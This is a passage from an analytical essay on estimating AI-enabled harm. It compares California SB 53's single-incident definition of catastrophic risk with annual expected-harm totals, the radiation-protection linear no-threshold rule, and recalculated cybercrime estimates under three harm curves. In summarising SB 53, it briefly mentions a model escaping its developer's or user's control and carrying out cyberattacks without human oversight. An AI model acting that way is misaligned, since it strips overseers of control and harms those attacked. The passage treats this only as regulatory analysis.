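The law can also require an estimate of single events. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of one incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property losses.

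The law covers only three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, and carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks. If one of them leads to harm, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

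An annual expected total cannot show whether a model meets this definition. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each cause $2 billion of damage, but none comes near the limit. Conversely, a 1% annual chance of a $50 billion attack adds only $0.5 billion to the total, although the attack would be 50 times the limit.

Anterola and colleagues' figures show how much the two measures can differ. Only two of their ten attack types average more than $1 billion of harm per success. They expect AI to add 0.0026 successes of these two types a year, or about one every 380 years. If every success did exactly the average harm for its type, AI would add $67.9 billion of harm a year but only about a 0.3% annual chance of an additional incident above $1 billion.

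The chance of an additional incident above $1 billion depends heavily on how harm varies around the average. Attacks through a shared supplier do $500 million of harm on average, and the model adds 0.35 successes a year. Suppose one in ten of these successes does $4.1 billion of harm and the others do $100 million each. The average and the annual total of $67.9 billion stay the same, but the chance of an additional incident above $1 billion rises to about 3.7% a year.

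Anterola and colleagues recognize the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference level for annual harm. They calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring annual harm below $1 billion. Meeting that target would be worthwhile, but it would not show that a developer had dealt with the risks SB 53 defines. Most of the reduction could come from preventing common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, which rarely cause a large single loss and often have a person directing them.

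### The case for a straight line

Despite these failures, linear aggregation can be a good approximation for small changes in exposure, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. If harm grows with the square of the number of exposures, for example, 1% more exposure adds 2.01% to harm and 5% more adds 10.25%, so each additional 1% of exposure adds about 2%.

In this example, 5% more exposure raises harm by about 10%, while a proportional estimate would predict only 5%. The curve is nearly straight over this range, but the straight line that fits it does not pass through zero. To use that line, an analyst needs to know the harm from one additional exposure, which here is twice the average harm per exposure so far. Dividing last year's total harm by last year's volume gives only the average. A company could estimate the harm from an additional exposure by comparing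 two periods with slightly different volumes, provided little else had changed. Even this method would fail if there were a sharp threshold, because a small increase in volume could take people across it.

Data are often too thin to support anything more complex than a straight line, which is another reason to use one. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a numerical estimate for biological attacks, because sophisticated ones are so rare that nobody can observe how often they happen, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. A curve would add another unknown. Even good data can fit several curves, as in the study of ethylene oxide. The assumption behind a straight line is at least obvious, so critics can say which way they think it errs.

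Radiation protection has relied on a similar defence for decades. Its *linear no-threshold rule* assumes that cancer risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. Multiplication therefore gives 50 deaths whether a million people receive a thousandth of a sievert each or 10,000 people receive a tenth of a sievert each. ICRP warns against predicting deaths from tiny doses, as in the first case.

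Supporters of the rule and critics such as the Health Physics Society disagree mainly about those tiny doses. The dispute persists because the expected deaths are so few compared with cancers from other causes that even very large studies have difficulty settling it.

Radiation protection also has two safeguards that most estimates of AI harm lack. ICRP halves its estimate of risk per unit of dose for most cancers when it moves from high doses to low ones, so it does not assume that the average from one range applies in another. It also limits the dose each person receives. For workers, the limit is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and a nuclear plant cannot meet it by showing that its workforce's total dose is low. An AI company that counts only harmful outputs has no equivalent check on the exposure of its heaviest users.

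The linear rule is also easier to defend as a precaution in radiation than in AI. Radiation estimates are extrapolated down from high doses, which overprotects people if harm is convex. AI estimates would be extrapolated up from single exposures, so convex harm would leave the heaviest users underprotected.

### One estimate with three harm curves

How much does the shape matter in practice? Anterola and colleagues' estimate can be recalculated with a harm term that bends. For each type of attack, let S₀ be the number of successes a year without the additional AI-assisted attempts, and S the number with them. Then

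harm with AI = harm without AI × (S / S₀)^k

When k is 1, harm is proportional to the number of successes and the result is the published estimate. As successes increase, harm grows more and more slowly when k is 0.5, and faster and faster when k is 2. All three keep the baseline at $500 billion. The values of k are illustrative, because nobody has measured k for cybercrime.

AI raises the number of successful phishing attacks from 8 million to 9.92 million, an increase of 24%. A proportional estimate therefore adds 24% to the existing $80 billion of harm, or $19.2 billion. The saturating estimate adds 11.4% (√1.24 − 1), or $9.1 billion, and the accelerating estimate adds 53.8% (1.24² − 1), or $43 billion. The table repeats these calculations for all ten types, and then for a case with ten times as many additional attempts, which represents AI systems that launch attacks by themselves.

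| Additional harm a year, in billions of dollars | Saturating (k = 0.5) | Proportional (k = 1) | Accelerating (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing only | 9.1 | 19.2 | 43.0 |
| All ten types | 32.6 | 67.9 | 147.7 |
| All ten types, ten times the additional attempts | 256 | 679 | 2,553 |

With the original number of attempts, the saturating figure is about half the proportional one and the accelerating figure is slightly more than double, which makes the accelerating figure 4.5 times the saturating one. Most of the difference comes from the slope at the baseline. When k is 2, doubling the slope alone would give $135.8 billion, and the bend in the curve adds only $11.9 billion.

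The baseline is a larger source of uncertainty. The outside estimate of the cost of cybercrime has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the proportional estimate ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. For a modest increase in attacks, better data on existing harm would probably improve the estimate more than a more accurate curve would. With ten times as many additional attempts, the choice of curve matters as much as the baseline, because both create a tenfold range in the estimate.

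Under public access, additional harm exceeds the $1 billion reference level on all three curves, even with the lowest baseline, where the saturating curve gives $6.5 billion. Under vetted access, a baseline of $500 billion gives estimates from $0.16 billion to $0.63 billion, all below the reference level. With a baseline of $1 trillion, whether harm stays below that level depends on the shape of the curve, since the proportional estimate is $0.63 billion and the accelerating one is about $1.3 billion.
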